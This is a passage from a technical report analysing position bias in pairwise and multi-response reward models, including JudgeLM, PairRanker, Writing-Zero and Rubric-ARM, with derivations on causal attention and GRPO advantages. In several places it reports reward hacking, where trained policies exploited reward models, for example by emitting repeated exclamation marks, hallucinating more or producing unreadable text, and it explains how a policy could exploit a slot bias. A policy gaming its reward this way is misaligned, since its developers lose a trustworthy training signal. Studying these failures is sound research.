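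With all the training data, the Molmo2-4B model averaged 71.2%, ahead of 69.5% for GPT-5 as a prompted judge. The prompted judges chose the best of four responses by comparing all six pairs. With only six comparisons, they saw each pair in just one order, so the procedure did not cancel their position bias.

The gain in speed is clearer. On one H100 GPU, multi-response scoring was about 1.9 times as fast as single-response scoring for pairs and up to 3.9 times as fast for four responses to a video, but only about twice as fast for four responses to an image. It saves time by processing the prompt once instead of once per response, so the saving is largest when the prompt is much longer than the responses. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of responses per video from 2 to 16, the time for multi-response scoring stayed nearly constant, while the time for single-response scoring grew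 in proportion to the number of responses.

Correcting for order at inference would cancel this gain. Scoring a pair in both orders takes two passes, the same number a single-response model needs. Averaging over every order of four responses takes 24 passes, while a single-response model needs four.

### The evidence on shuffling

Yang and colleagues mention shuffling in one sentence. They write that they randomly shuffled the responses within each training sample "to prevent the model from developing position bias". They don't state whether they drew a new order in each epoch or shuffled only once, and they report no training run without shuffling.

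Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show how much position bias remains, because a reward model can be more accurate than its rivals and still change many of its judgments when the responses are reordered. Accuracy can also depend on the order of responses in the benchmarks, which they don't state. They built the four-response versions of their benchmarks by sampling from the full rankings and, for images, "preserving their relative ranking order". That phrase probably describes the labels. If it also described the order in the prompt, the best response would always come first, and any remaining bias toward the first position would raise the multi-response model's accuracy without affecting the single-response model's.

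Measuring the flip rate would take only one more pass per pair. *AesRM* (2026), which presents a reward model that compares the aesthetic quality of two videos, includes this test. In that test, UniRM, a general pairwise reward model included for comparison, changed its preference on 29.89% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.44% in another. Yang and colleagues plan to release their model's weights and benchmark data upon publication, which would let others run the same test.

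Their training data show how few of the possible orders three epochs can cover.

| Source of training samples | Samples used | Responses per sample | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets of pairs | 252,169 | 2 | 2 |
| MM-RLHF | 16,321 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 120 |
| VLFeedback | 63,448 | 4 | 24 |
| Nectar | 47,862 | 7 | 5,040 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 56,635 | 2 to 13 | 2 to 6.2 billion |

Even with a new order in each epoch, the model trains on at most 0.06% of the possible orders of a Nectar sample.

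Over three epochs, the best response in the Nectar samples appears in each of the seven positions about 20,500 times, which is plenty of evidence against a fixed position bonus. Even training on all 5,040 orders might not be enough to prevent effects that depend on which responses come before others.

### The limit that causal attention sets

The derivation below is original to this report. It starts from the fact that, under causal attention, a candidate's hidden state depends only on the prompt, the candidate itself and the candidates before it. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) describes this property for decision models, which choose among listed actions.

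1. Put three responses in the order A, B, C. The score of A depends on the prompt and A, and the score of B depends on the prompt, A and B. Neither can depend on C, which comes later, so the difference between the scores of A and B is the same whatever C contains.
2. Now suppose the model is order-invariant, so that this difference is the same in all six orders. It must then be independent of C in every order, even when C comes first. Since any two responses can take the first two slots, the same is true of every pair.
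3. Write d(A, B) for the score of A minus the score of B. The scores from one pass are ordinary numbers, so the differences add up: d(A, B) + d(B, C) = d(A, C).
4. Choose any response R as a fixed reference point and define u(A) = d(A, R). Applying step 3 to A, B and R gives d(A, B) = u(A) − u(B).

For a given prompt, each response therefore has a fixed score u, whichever responses accompany it. A single-response reward model could produce exactly the same differences in score between responses. The training loss and the ranking depend only on these differences, so the only benefit of processing the responses together is speed.

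For example, suppose the prompt is a maths problem, response A gives the answer 12, B gives 13, and C contains a careful proof that the answer is 13. A good judge would use C to decide between A and B. The model can do this if C comes first, but if C comes last, the scores of A and B are already fixed when the model reaches the proof. A model that uses the proof whenever it can will therefore separate A and B more clearly in some orders than in others. To give the same score difference in every order, it has to ignore C when it scores A and B.

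The argument also covers longer lists, since any two responses can still come first. It doesn't depend on the training loss, and it still applies if the model averages the hidden states over each response's own tokens, because those tokens can't attend to later responses. If only the ranking has to stay the same, the model must still rank A and B the same way whatever C contains, so it has one fixed ranking of all possible responses to the prompt.

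A causal model can compare two responses and still be order-invariant. It could give the first response a score of 0 and the second a score equal to its margin over the first. If A is better than B by 1 point, the scores are 0 and −1 in the order A, B, and 0 and 1 in the order B, A. A wins by 1 point in both orders, and the margin can depend on any detail of the two texts.

A model that takes both pairs and longer lists loses this freedom if it is order-invariant on the longer lists. As long as the prompt doesn't state how many responses will follow, adding C after A and B doesn't change their scores, so the model scores a pair the same way it scores those two responses at the start of a longer list. If the score differences on longer lists come from fixed scores, so do the differences on pairs. Yang and colleagues' model takes both pairs and longer lists.

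Because of this limit, the theoretical guarantee for shuffling often doesn't apply to a causal model with three or more responses. The guarantee requires a model that can represent the average of its scores over all orders. A causal model often can't, because A's average score depends on B and C, but its score in the first slot can't depend on either. The model with the lowest loss may then depend on order. In the maths example, a model that uses the proof when it comes first has a lower loss than one that always ignores it. More data, epochs or orders per sample would not remove this dependence, though shuffling would still penalise a fixed bonus for the first slot.

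Yang and colleagues attribute their model's advantage to direct comparison between responses. If they are right about the four-response benchmarks, the model's score differences must depend to some extent on the order of the responses. If they don't, the advantage must come from something else, such as the N-way loss. The derivation doesn't give the size of the order effect. It could be too small to change many verdicts, although Amit measured flip rates of 7.2% to 18.2% in three causal decision models that score candidates in a similar way.

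### Ways around the limit

One exception is to sort the responses into a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, before the model reads them. The model then receives the same input however the responses arrive, so reordering them cannot change its verdict, and it can still use earlier responses when judging later ones. When Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on decision models in *DeciForm*, it eliminated the order flips. They assess prediction quality separately, because a stable output can still be wrong.

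The network can still be sensitive to order when its inputs are sorted. If it favours the first slot, alphabetical sorting turns that into a preference for responses that begin with letters early in the alphabet. A flip test would not reveal this problem, and a policy could learn to exploit it. Amit objects that sorting requires an order suited to the task and can discard uncertainty about ties.

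Another exception is averaging each response's score over all orders. The averaged score of A includes orders in which B and C come first, so it can reflect a comparison with both. Averaging takes more compute, and Amit notes that it doesn't stop the model from learning features that depend on order.

A developer could also have the model compute all its scores from tokens placed after the last response, so that every score can draw on every response. The same is true of a generative reward model, which generates its verdict after processing the whole list, and of a model without causal attention. None of these designs guarantees order invariance, but they allow a model to be order-invariant while still comparing responses.

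### Position bias in policy training

Yang and colleagues used their reward model in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that judges each response against others to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, and the reward model scores them. GRPO then standardizes the scores within the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

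Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Because of the division, the advantages do not reflect how far apart the scores were.

Suppose four responses are equally good and the reward model adds a bonus b to the first. The group mean rises by b/4, so the first response is 0.75b above the mean and the other three are 0.25b below it. The standard deviation is 0.433b. Dividing cancels b and leaves advantages of +1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by N − 1 instead of N, they are +1.5 and −0.5. A bonus of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 10. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a bonus has to be well above that constant.)

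When the responses differ in quality, the size of the bonus matters again. The table shows the effect of adding 0.2 to the first response's score.

| Scores without the bonus | Advantages without the bonus | Advantages with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0, −1.41, 0, +1.41 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.28, −0.52, +0.43, +1.38 |

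In the last row, the bonus hardly matters. In the middle row, the worst response gets no penalty and the second worst gets the largest. Groups like these are likely to be common in GRPO.

If the order is random, this error is noise. Each of four equally good responses has the same chance of getting the +1.73, so its expected advantage is zero. The order in which the policy generated the responses is usually as good as a random one, because the responses are independent samples and the first is on average as good as the fourth.

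If the bonus of 0.2 falls equally often on each response in the middle row, the responses' average advantages are −0.99, −0.44, +0.32 and +1.12. The ranking is correct, but the noise weakens the signal for the best and worst responses.

The error becomes systematic when a response's place depends on its content. If the software places responses in the order the policy finishes them, short responses would tend to come first, and a bonus for the first slot would train the policy to write short responses. Sorting responses by length or alphabetically, or always putting a reference answer in the same slot, has the same kind of effect. Shuffling the responses before scoring prevents this. Yang and colleagues don't state the order in which they presented the policy's responses to the reward model.

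The multi-response reward model was used to train Molmo2-4B as the policy for 500 steps, with four responses per prompt. This policy was compared with one trained using a single-response reward model. A GPT-4 judge graded both on three benchmarks of open-ended answers.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | Multi-response reward model | Single-response reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision (win rate) | 54.6% | 60.2% (+5.6) | 55.8% (+1.2) |
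| LLaVA-Bench (score) | 92.4 | 97.0 (+4.6) | 91.6 (−0.8) |
| MMHal (score from 0 to 6) | 3.98 | 4.25 (+0.27) | 4.17 (+0.19) |

The single-response figures come from the most stable of four training runs. Two of the other three ended in reward hacking, where a policy scores well without giving better answers. One of those policies responded to every input with repeated exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

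Yang and colleagues conclude that comparative scores give the policy a more informative and stable signal. The comparison supports this only in part, because none of the four single-response runs used the same settings as the multi-response run. The multi-response run updated all the policy's weights except those that process images, with a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵ and a penalty of 0.05 for drifting from the original model. The reported single-response run trained only a small set of added weights, at half the learning rate and with a penalty of 0.02. GRPO also subtracts the group mean from the scores of any reward model, so a single-response model gives the policy a relative signal too. The single-response model's lower accuracy might explain the weaker results just as well.

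The gains are good evidence that the multi-response reward model is useful for training a policy, but they aren't evidence of order invariance. A policy can improve even if position bias distorts many of the advantages it is trained on, as long as the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. A direct test would score the same groups of four responses in several orders and measure how much each response's advantage changes.

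## JudgeLM: training on both orders instead of judging twice

Yang and colleagues shuffled their responses but reported no training run without shuffling. *JudgeLM*, from 2023, compares training with and without swapped answers and reports how often the verdict changes when the two answers switch positions. JudgeLM is a fine-tuned judge that writes a score for each of two answers. Its developers built it to evaluate chatbots, but it works like a generative reward model, and they also tested it on RewardBench. Training with swapped answers made its verdicts more consistent, but about four-fifths of the inconsistency remained.

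### How a sample changes when the answers trade places

The developers started from Vicuna, a family of chat models based on Meta's LLaMA, in sizes of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. For each of 105,000 tasks, they drew two answers at random from a pool written mostly by 11 language models. GPT-4 scored both answers from 1 to 10 and explained the scores. They then trained JudgeLM to write the same output, with the two scores on the first line and the explanation below. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie.

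Swap augmentation exchanges the answers in the prompt and rewrites the teacher's judgment to match. In one sample, the question is how many albums a band with two albums would have made if it had produced two more. GPT-4 gave 10 points to the first answer, "4", and 1 point to the second, which breaks off mid-sentence. In the swapped sample, the unfinished answer comes first, the score line changes from "10 1" to "1 10", and the labels "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" are swapped throughout the explanation.

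A judge trained this way can still confuse the answers' names. In an example that the developers present as a success, the judge gave one answer 8 points and the other 2 in both orders. But in one order, its explanation called the better answer "Assistant 1" in the first sentence and "Assistant 2" in the next. This confusion could not affect the scores because JudgeLM writes them before the explanation, but it could affect them in a judge that reasons before scoring.

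The swapped label also keeps any mistake the teacher made. GPT-4 judged each training pair in one order, and on the validation set it changed its verdict for 14% of pairs when the order changed. Swapping cannot correct labels that depended on the order, but it spreads the errors over both slots, so the student no longer learns from them to favour the slot GPT-4 favoured.

*JudgeLM* describes the swapped version as a new training sample, which would mean the model trains on both orders of each pair. But the training command released with *JudgeLM* sets "swap_aug_ratio" to 0.5, and the name suggests that the software swaps a random half of the samples. In that case, each pass over the data shows every pair in only one order, and swap augmentation is the same as random shuffling.

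### What the ablation found

The main test of swap augmentation used the 7B model, 3,500 training samples and a validation set of 5,000 pairs. The table compares its result with those of other versions of JudgeLM, all judging without a reference answer. "Plain" means without swap augmentation or two other methods that concern reference answers.

| Judge | Training samples | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Changed, favouring first slot | Changed, favouring second slot |
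|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain | 3,500 | 75.87% | 73.45% | 19.83% | 6.72% |
| 7B, swap augmentation | 3,500 | 76.51% | 78.89% | 15.34% | 5.77% |
| 7B, explanation before scores | 3,500 | 75.54% | 74.39% | 15.05% | 10.56% |
| 7B, plain | 10,000 | 78.89% | 78.25% | 17.30% | 4.45% |
| 7B, plain | 100,000 | 83.71% | 82.62% | 12.31% | 5.07% |
| 33B, plain | 3,500 | 85.38% | 85.16% | 9.34% | 5.50% |
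| 33B, plain | 100,000 | 90.06% | 87.93% | 6.85% | 5.22% |
| 33B, all three methods | 100,000 | 89.03% | 91.36% | 5.55% | 3.09% |

Swap augmentation cut the share of changed verdicts from 26.55% to 21.11%. Both figures count a change from a win to a tie, so they are higher than a flip rate with forced choices would be. Changes in favour of the first slot still outnumbered the others by 2.7 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 before. With 5,000 pairs, the choice of test pairs can't explain the gain, although variation between training runs could explain part of it. In a second ablation, which started from LLaMA-7B instead of Vicuna, swap augmentation raised consistency from 69.59% to 73.50%, a similar but smaller gain.

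The difference between the last two columns is again misleading in the row for explanations before scores. Writing the explanation first shrank that difference from 13 points to 4.5, much more than swap augmentation did, but raised consistency by less than one point. Most of the drop in errors favouring the first slot was offset by a rise in errors favouring the second.

So much bias survived probably partly because training was short. With the settings listed for the main models, three passes over 3,500 samples in batches of 128 make about 82 updates. A small position bonus adds little to the loss, so that may well be too few updates to remove it.

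The plain training data were also probably close to balanced. The developers drew the two answers at random, and GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second slot on the validation set. The plain judge leaned strongly towards the first, so its bias probably came from Vicuna or from the architecture. If so, the ablation compares two fairly balanced training sets, and we can learn little from it about how swapping would affect a dataset in which the better response always comes first.

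More data had about the same effect on consistency as swapping. The plain 7B judge reached 78.25% with 10,000 samples, nearly matching the judge trained with swap augmentation on 3,500, and it agreed with GPT-4 more often. With 100,000 samples, all three methods together raised the 7B judge's consistency by only one point, to 83.57%, while its agreement with GPT-4 fell to 81.11%. The 33B judge gained 3.4 points of consistency. These larger comparisons do not isolate the effect of swapping, because the final judges also had to learn to work both with and without reference answers. Even with all three methods, the 33B judge changed its verdict on 8.6% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

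Its consistency also depended on the format of the prompt. Training had removed most of the bias on familiar prompts, and the 33B judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 92.37% of pairs when it had a reference answer. Some of the bias returned when the prompt format was unfamiliar. When the developers placed the reference inside a 400-word paragraph, consistency fell to 89.00% and the share of changes favouring the second slot rose from 4% to 8%.

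The developers also ran the swap test on two other fine-tuned judges. Without a reference answer, PandaLM-7B was consistent on 74.78% of pairs and Auto-J-13B on 84.34%. *JudgeLM* reports that its 7B judge beat both on every metric, but Auto-J was slightly more consistent in this condition.

### Both orders or a random order

For pairs, both-order training and random shuffling have the same expected loss, so the same model minimises both. The difference is in the noise, which the formula for a fixed first-position bonus can be used to estimate. (This calculation, like the earlier one, is not a published result.)

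If pairs have a quality margin of 1 and the model has no bonus, each pair with the better response first pushes the bonus up with a strength of 0.27, and each pair with the better response second pushes it down equally hard. These pushes cancel exactly when both orders of every pair are in the same batch. In a batch of 128 pairs in random order, the average push is typically 0.024 up or down. A real bonus of b produces a corrective push of about 0.2b, so the noise in a single batch is larger than the correction whenever the bonus is below about 0.12.

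The noise averages out over thousands of batches, so it matters mainly in short training runs. Both-order training also loses some of this advantage if the two copies of a pair are in different batches.

Training on both orders doubles the computation for each pass over the data. A developer with plenty of labelled pairs could use the extra computation to train on new pairs in random order, which would also teach the model about quality. Training on both orders makes more sense when labels are scarce, as they were in JudgeLM's ablation.

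Covering every order is impractical for longer lists. A compromise is to include each list twice, once in a random order and once in the reverse of that order. Every response then comes before every other exactly once, although a response in the middle slot stays there.

### Judging in both orders

The older remedy keeps training the same and runs the trained judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues used it for MT-Bench and declared a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. *JudgeLM* argues that this doubles the computation and "does not improve the reliability of LLM judges", because the judge is as biased as before.

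Averaging a judge's scores over both orders leaves the judge biased, but the final verdict on a pair no longer depends on the order, provided that the judge's output is not random. No training method guarantees this. A first-position bonus cancels out even if its size is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt.

Declaring a tie after a disagreement is also order-invariant, but it discards information. If a judge gives A and B 9 and 5 points in one order and 6 and 7 in the other, averaging favours A by 1.5 points, while the tie rule treats them as equal. For the 7B judge with swap augmentation, the rule would turn about a fifth of all pairs into ties, in addition to any pairs the judge already ties in both orders.

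An order-invariant verdict can still be wrong. In one of JudgeLM's examples, the task was to categorise four flowers. One answer labelled them as shrubs, annuals and perennials, and the other only repeated the list. A judge trained without swap augmentation gave 8 points to whichever answer came first and 6 to the other. Averaging the two orders gives each answer 7 points, which doesn't identify the better one. A judge trained with swap augmentation gave the useful answer 8 and the bare list 2 in both orders. The developers chose the example to make their point, but it does show that averaging can remove the effect of position without improving the judge's assessment of the content, which training may improve.

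The objection that judging twice takes too much compute is weaker. JudgeLM-7B scored 5,000 pairs on eight GPUs in 3 minutes without explanations and in 50 minutes with them, so a second pass without explanations would add about 3 minutes. The second pass takes more compute with a generative reward model that reasons at length before its verdict, or in reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores new responses at every step. A developer can also train on both orders and still judge twice, since a less biased judge produces fewer disagreements between the two orders to average out.

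### Pairwise reward models that do both

Some of the earliest pairwise models with numeric output already combined the two remedies. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) presented PairRanker, the method behind the reward model PairRM. PairRanker reads a prompt and two responses together and scores each response. Its labels came from automatic metrics that compare each response with a reference answer. PairRanker has no causal mask, and Jiang and colleagues attribute its order sensitivity to position embeddings. They shuffled the two responses within each training pair "so that the model learns to be consistent with itself".

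Despite that consistency, PairRanker by default still scores every pair in both orders when used, then adds up each response's margins over all the others. With the 11 responses per prompt in its dataset, this takes 110 passes. A version that takes only 20 passes goes through the list once, compares the best response so far with the next one in both orders, and keeps the winner. The forerunner *PairReranker* (2022) used the same procedure.

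The version that uses less compute is unaffected by the order within each pair, but its final choice can depend on the order of the list. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The procedure picks C if it starts with A and B, but A if it starts with B and C. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the list first, which makes the effect of list order random. Adding up all the margins removes the effect.

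Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put both orders into the training loss itself. Their reward model reads a prompt and two responses but returns a single number S for the whole input. The "chosen" input has the preferred response first, and the "rejected" input contains the same two responses in the opposite order. The loss for a preferred response A and a rejected response B is

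loss = −log sigmoid(S(A, B) − S(B, A))

After training, the same subtraction determines the verdict. Swapping A and B only reverses the sign of the result, so the verdict cannot depend on which response comes first, and two identical responses always tie.

Kumar and colleagues describe the flip as a way to mitigate input-order bias, but this loss does not train the network to avoid it. Adding the same constant to S for every input leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. A model could therefore give every input a high score, as if the first response were always better, without penalty. Random shuffling with a loss on a single order would penalise that. The method is safe as long as the verdict uses both orders, but a single score compared with a threshold of zero would be hard to interpret.

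For reinforcement learning, Kumar and colleagues suggest leaving the second response empty, which gives each response its own score in one pass. Order then has no effect, but the model no longer compares responses. They found that comparing responses matched human preferences better than scoring each one directly.

### How many orders a longer list needs

The cost of judging in several orders depends mostly on whether the model reads pairs or the whole list.

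| Method | Passes for N responses | 4 responses | 11 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-response model | N | 4 | 11 |
| Pairwise model, each pair in one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 55 |
| Pairwise model, each pair in both orders | N(N − 1) | 12 | 110 |
| Pairwise model, one run through the list, both orders | 2(N − 1) | 6 | 20 |
| N-way model, one order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N-way model, all orders | N! | 24 | 39,916,800 |

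JudgeLM can take three answers in one prompt. The 33B judge's rankings in this format matched its pairwise rankings in 93.48% of cases. That figure measures agreement between the two formats, so a ranking that matches in one order could still change in another.

A developer who wants the speed of an N-way model can average over a few random orders instead of all of them. The best evidence on how many orders are enough comes from lists of score options rather than lists of responses. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that read one response and choose a score from a list of described options. They changed the order of the options and averaged the scores over up to ten orders.

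For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%. The judges with the strongest position bias benefited most. Simple averaging predicts similar proportions. If each order adds independent noise, the noise variance with K orders is proportional to 1/K, so three orders achieve 74% of the reduction that ten achieve, and five achieve 89%. Lists of responses therefore probably have similar diminishing returns, but the number of orders a reward model needs also depends on how large its order effects are and how close the responses are in quality.

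Xu and colleagues also compared random orders with a balanced set, made of every rotation of the list and of its reverse. For five options, this gives ten orders, which put each option in each place twice and before each other option exactly half the time. Rotating only the original list would not balance which option comes first in each pair. Seven responses would need 14 passes. In 10 of 12 comparisons, though, the balanced set's agreement with human ratings was not statistically detectably better than that of ten random orders.

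With only two responses, using both orders is worthwhile. Opposite orders cancel a position bonus exactly, but two random draws give the same order half the time, which leaves the bonus in place.

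## Generative reward models trained by reinforcement learning: Writing-Zero and Rubric-ARM

JudgeLM was trained to imitate GPT-4's written judgments, but several newer generative reward models learn by reinforcement learning instead. The model writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a simple rule rewards it if the verdict matches the annotators' choice. Writing-Zero and Rubric-ARM both trained such models with the order of responses balanced or shuffled, then tested them for position bias. Both found little or no average preference for either position, but neither reported how often the verdict on a given pair changes when the order is swapped.

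### What a reward for correct verdicts does to position bias

In this kind of training, the reward model is the policy. It generates a group of judgments for each pair of responses, and GRPO computes advantages from the judgments' rewards.

The guarantee for shuffling relied on a convex loss, but rewarding correct verdicts doesn't produce a convex loss. The unpublished calculation below uses the same quality margin g and first-position bonus b as before. It assumes the model picks the better response with probability sigmoid(g + b) when that response comes first and sigmoid(g − b) when it comes second. The table gives the expected share of correct verdicts when both orders are equally common.

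| First-position bonus b | Margin g = 1 | Margin g = 0 | Margin g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 55.1% | 50.0% | 44.9% |

If the model rates the better response higher, a position bonus lowers its average reward, and training moves the bonus towards zero. If it rates the two responses equally, the bonus doesn't change the average reward. If it rates the worse response higher, the bonus raises the average reward, because choosing by position is right half the time and choosing by content is usually wrong. GRPO's standardization of the rewards changes how strongly training moves the bonus, but not in which direction. In reinforcement learning, shuffling therefore reduces position bias only to the extent that the model already judges the training pairs correctly. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast,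 zero is the best bonus in all three cases.

Shuffling also can't correct a model that always picks the second slot if the model is trained with GRPO. When all the judgments in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This model's judgments in a group are either all right or all wrong, depending on the order of the responses, so they always earn the same reward. Rubric-ARM's judge writes seven judgments per prompt during training. If it picked one slot 95% of the time, all seven would agree in about 70% of groups.

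### Writing-Zero: balanced data and a lean towards the second response

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, built a pairwise reward model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, from the language model Qwen3-32B-Base. Given a request and two responses, the reward model writes criteria suited to the request, compares the responses against them, and scores each response between 0 and 10. The researchers then used this reward model to train a policy, which they named Writing-Zero.

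Jia and colleagues started with about 30,000 pairs of written responses. They scored the pairs with a single-response reward model and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred response had a high score and a wide lead. They drew 1,000 of these pairs for a first round of fine-tuning and put each pair into a prompt in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote judgments for the resulting 2,000 prompts and gave the higher score to the first response in about 60% of them. With balanced orders and no ties, a 60% share means that Claude favored the preferred response 20 percentage points more often when that response came first.

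Jia and colleagues kept a pair only if Claude had judged it correctly in both orders. Half of the pairs met this condition, even though all had been selected for a wide quality gap. The fine-tuning set contained 500 pairs, each in both orders and with correct verdicts, so the better response came first in exactly half of the 1,000 samples.

After one pass over this set, the reward model had a significant position bias in favour of the second response. The labels and the teacher don't easily explain this, since the labels were balanced and Claude had favoured the first response. JudgeLM also had the opposite bias to its teacher. The reward model's bias more likely came from the base model or its architecture, although Jia and colleagues don't report which position Qwen3-32B-Base favoured before fine-tuning. One pass over 1,000 samples gave the model little opportunity to unlearn the bias.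 The filter may also have weakened the correction, because pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders are probably easy, and training on easy pairs penalises position bias least.

The reinforcement learning stage also used balanced data. Jia and colleagues balanced it by including swapped pairs, not by drawing a random order for each sample, and they don't state whether every pair appeared in both orders at this stage. They report no training run on unbalanced data, so their results can't show how much the balancing contributed.

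### Balance on average and agreement on each pair

During reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts favoring the first response rose gradually to about 50%. Jia and colleagues conclude that this stage largely corrected the bias. However, the share varied from batch to batch, and this variance did not shrink during training.

To reduce it, they multiplied the advantage of each correct judgment by a weight. Let F be the number of verdicts for the first response in the batch, L the number for the second, and B the batch size:

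weight = L / (B/2), if the better response came first

weight = F / (B/2), if the better response came second

Incorrect verdicts keep their original advantage. If 60 of the 100 verdicts in a batch favor the first response and 40 favor the second, correct verdicts for the first get a weight of 0.8 and correct verdicts for the second get 1.2. If all 100 are correct, each slot has a total weight of 48, so the formula evens out the two slots' influence within the batch. Jia and colleagues report that the weighting visibly reduced the variance of the share, but they don't quantify the reduction.

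The weights depend only on the totals for the batch. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the model that flips on 20 pairs in each direction picks each slot half the time. Its weights would all be 1, so the formula would not change its training, even though order decides 40% of its verdicts.

The variance of the share gives some information about such flips, but only if both copies of each pair are in the same batch. An order-invariant judge then picks the first slot in exactly half the prompts of every batch. In batches of 64 pairs, the share for a judge with a 40% flip rate, balanced between the two slots, would have a standard deviation of about 4.0 percentage points. If the copies are spread over different batches at random, even a perfect judge's share has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points in batches of 128 prompts, because the number of prompts with the better response first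 varies by chance. These figures ignore sampling noise and are not from Jia and colleagues. They expected the variance to approach zero on balanced data, but this requires each batch to be balanced.

The way Jia and colleagues selected prompts makes such balance harder to maintain. They removed prompts that the model judged correctly every time or incorrectly every time, which can leave one order of a pair in training without the other. This filter may have helped correct the model's average bias towards one slot. If a model favours the second slot, it will often be right every time when the better response is second, and the filter removes those prompts. The remaining prompts would more often have the better response first, which would push the model towards the first slot. But when the slot decides every judgment of a pair, the model is always right in one order and always wrong in the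 other, so the filter removes both. Late in training, it removed more than 95% of prompts, and Jia and colleagues had to stop before accuracy on their test set had clearly converged.

They also reduced the reward for a correct verdict when the better response led by less than 2 points, multiplying it by half the lead. They wanted to make the model more sensitive to small differences in quality, but the rule also penalises some position effects that a plain reward for correctness would miss. For example, if the better response leads by 1.5 points in both orders, each verdict earns 0.75. If a position bonus changes the leads to 2.5 and 0.5, both verdicts are still correct, but they earn 1 and 0.25, which lowers the average to 0.625.

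Jia and colleagues report no flip rate or both-order accuracy for the trained reward model. It was right on 57.5% of pairs in their main writing test. If it were equally accurate in each order, its flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 85%.

An average lean toward one position matters for how Jia and colleagues used the reward model. For each request, the policy writes a group of responses, and the software picks one at random as a reference. The reward model compares the responses with this reference. A response that scores higher gets an advantage of +1 and any other gets −1, without GRPO's subtraction of the group mean. Suppose the reference always came second and the reward model picked the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The average advantage would then be +0.2 instead of zero, which would reinforce good and bad responses alike. Jia and colleagues don't state the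 order they used for these comparisons. A reward model with no average lean avoids this shift, but if its choice on individual pairs changes with the order, some responses would still get the wrong sign.

Writing-Zero scored 3.84 on the paper's in-house writing test, compared with 2.83 for a policy trained with a single-response reward model. The single-response model was more accurate than the pairwise model on the same writing pairs, at 64.7%, and response order could not affect its scores. But the policy trained with it learned to exploit those scores and at one point produced mostly unreadable text. A pairwise model can therefore be better for training a policy even though it is exposed to position bias.

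### Rubric-ARM: the same benchmarks in three orders

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced Rubric-ARM in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who studied lists of score options.) Rubric-ARM consists of two models fine-tuned from Qwen-3-8B. The first reads only the prompt and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. The second, the judge, reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, checks each criterion, and picks a winner. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the two models alternately by reinforcement learning and randomly shuffled the responses while training the judge.

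They then tested Rubric-ARM and four other reward models on six sets of response pairs, with the pairs in the dataset's original order, with every pair flipped, and with each pair flipped at random. Two of the sets come from RewardBench, and the other four test whether responses follow instructions. RRM-7B and the two versions of RM-R1-7B are reward models that reason at length before choosing. Rubric-RM is an earlier model with the same two-part design as Rubric-ARM but no reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the percent accuracy in the two fixed orders and then with random flips.

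| Test set | RRM-7B | RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 73.9 / 82.1 / 77.7 | 82.1 / 82.4 / 83.0 | 87.1 / 82.7 / 85.3 | 87.4 / 88.7 / 88.2 | 89.9 / 88.4 / 89.4 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 61.6 / 72.1 / 69.5 | 63.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 67.3 / 69.5 / 67.3 | 74.6 / 73.5 / 74.1 | 79.4 / 80.3 / 79.6 |
| FollowBench | 53.8 / 64.7 / 65.5 | 57.1 / 56.3 / 56.3 | 79.0 / 70.6 / 69.7 | 79.8 / 75.6 / 76.1 | 84.9 / 85.7 / 85.7 |
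| PPE-IFEval | 29.6 / 75.8 / 51.0 | 54.8 / 50.4 / 55.2 | 52.8 / 54.7 / 51.0 | 70.8 / 67.2 / 67.0 | 71.8 / 71.0 / 70.8 |
| InfoBench | 62.3 / 74.2 / 68.2 | 81.8 / 69.9 / 71.3 | 78.3 / 68.4 / 70.3 | 80.9 / 78.5 / 80.8 | 86.1 / 87.9 / 86.1 |
| IFBench | 30.2 / 74.2 / 53.2 | 53.8 / 54.1 / 55.2 | 53.2 / 60.6 / 56.5 | 66.4 / 64.4 / 65.4 | 65.3 / 66.9 / 65.9 |
| Average range | 22.08 | 4.58 | 6.15 | 2.47 | 1.27 |

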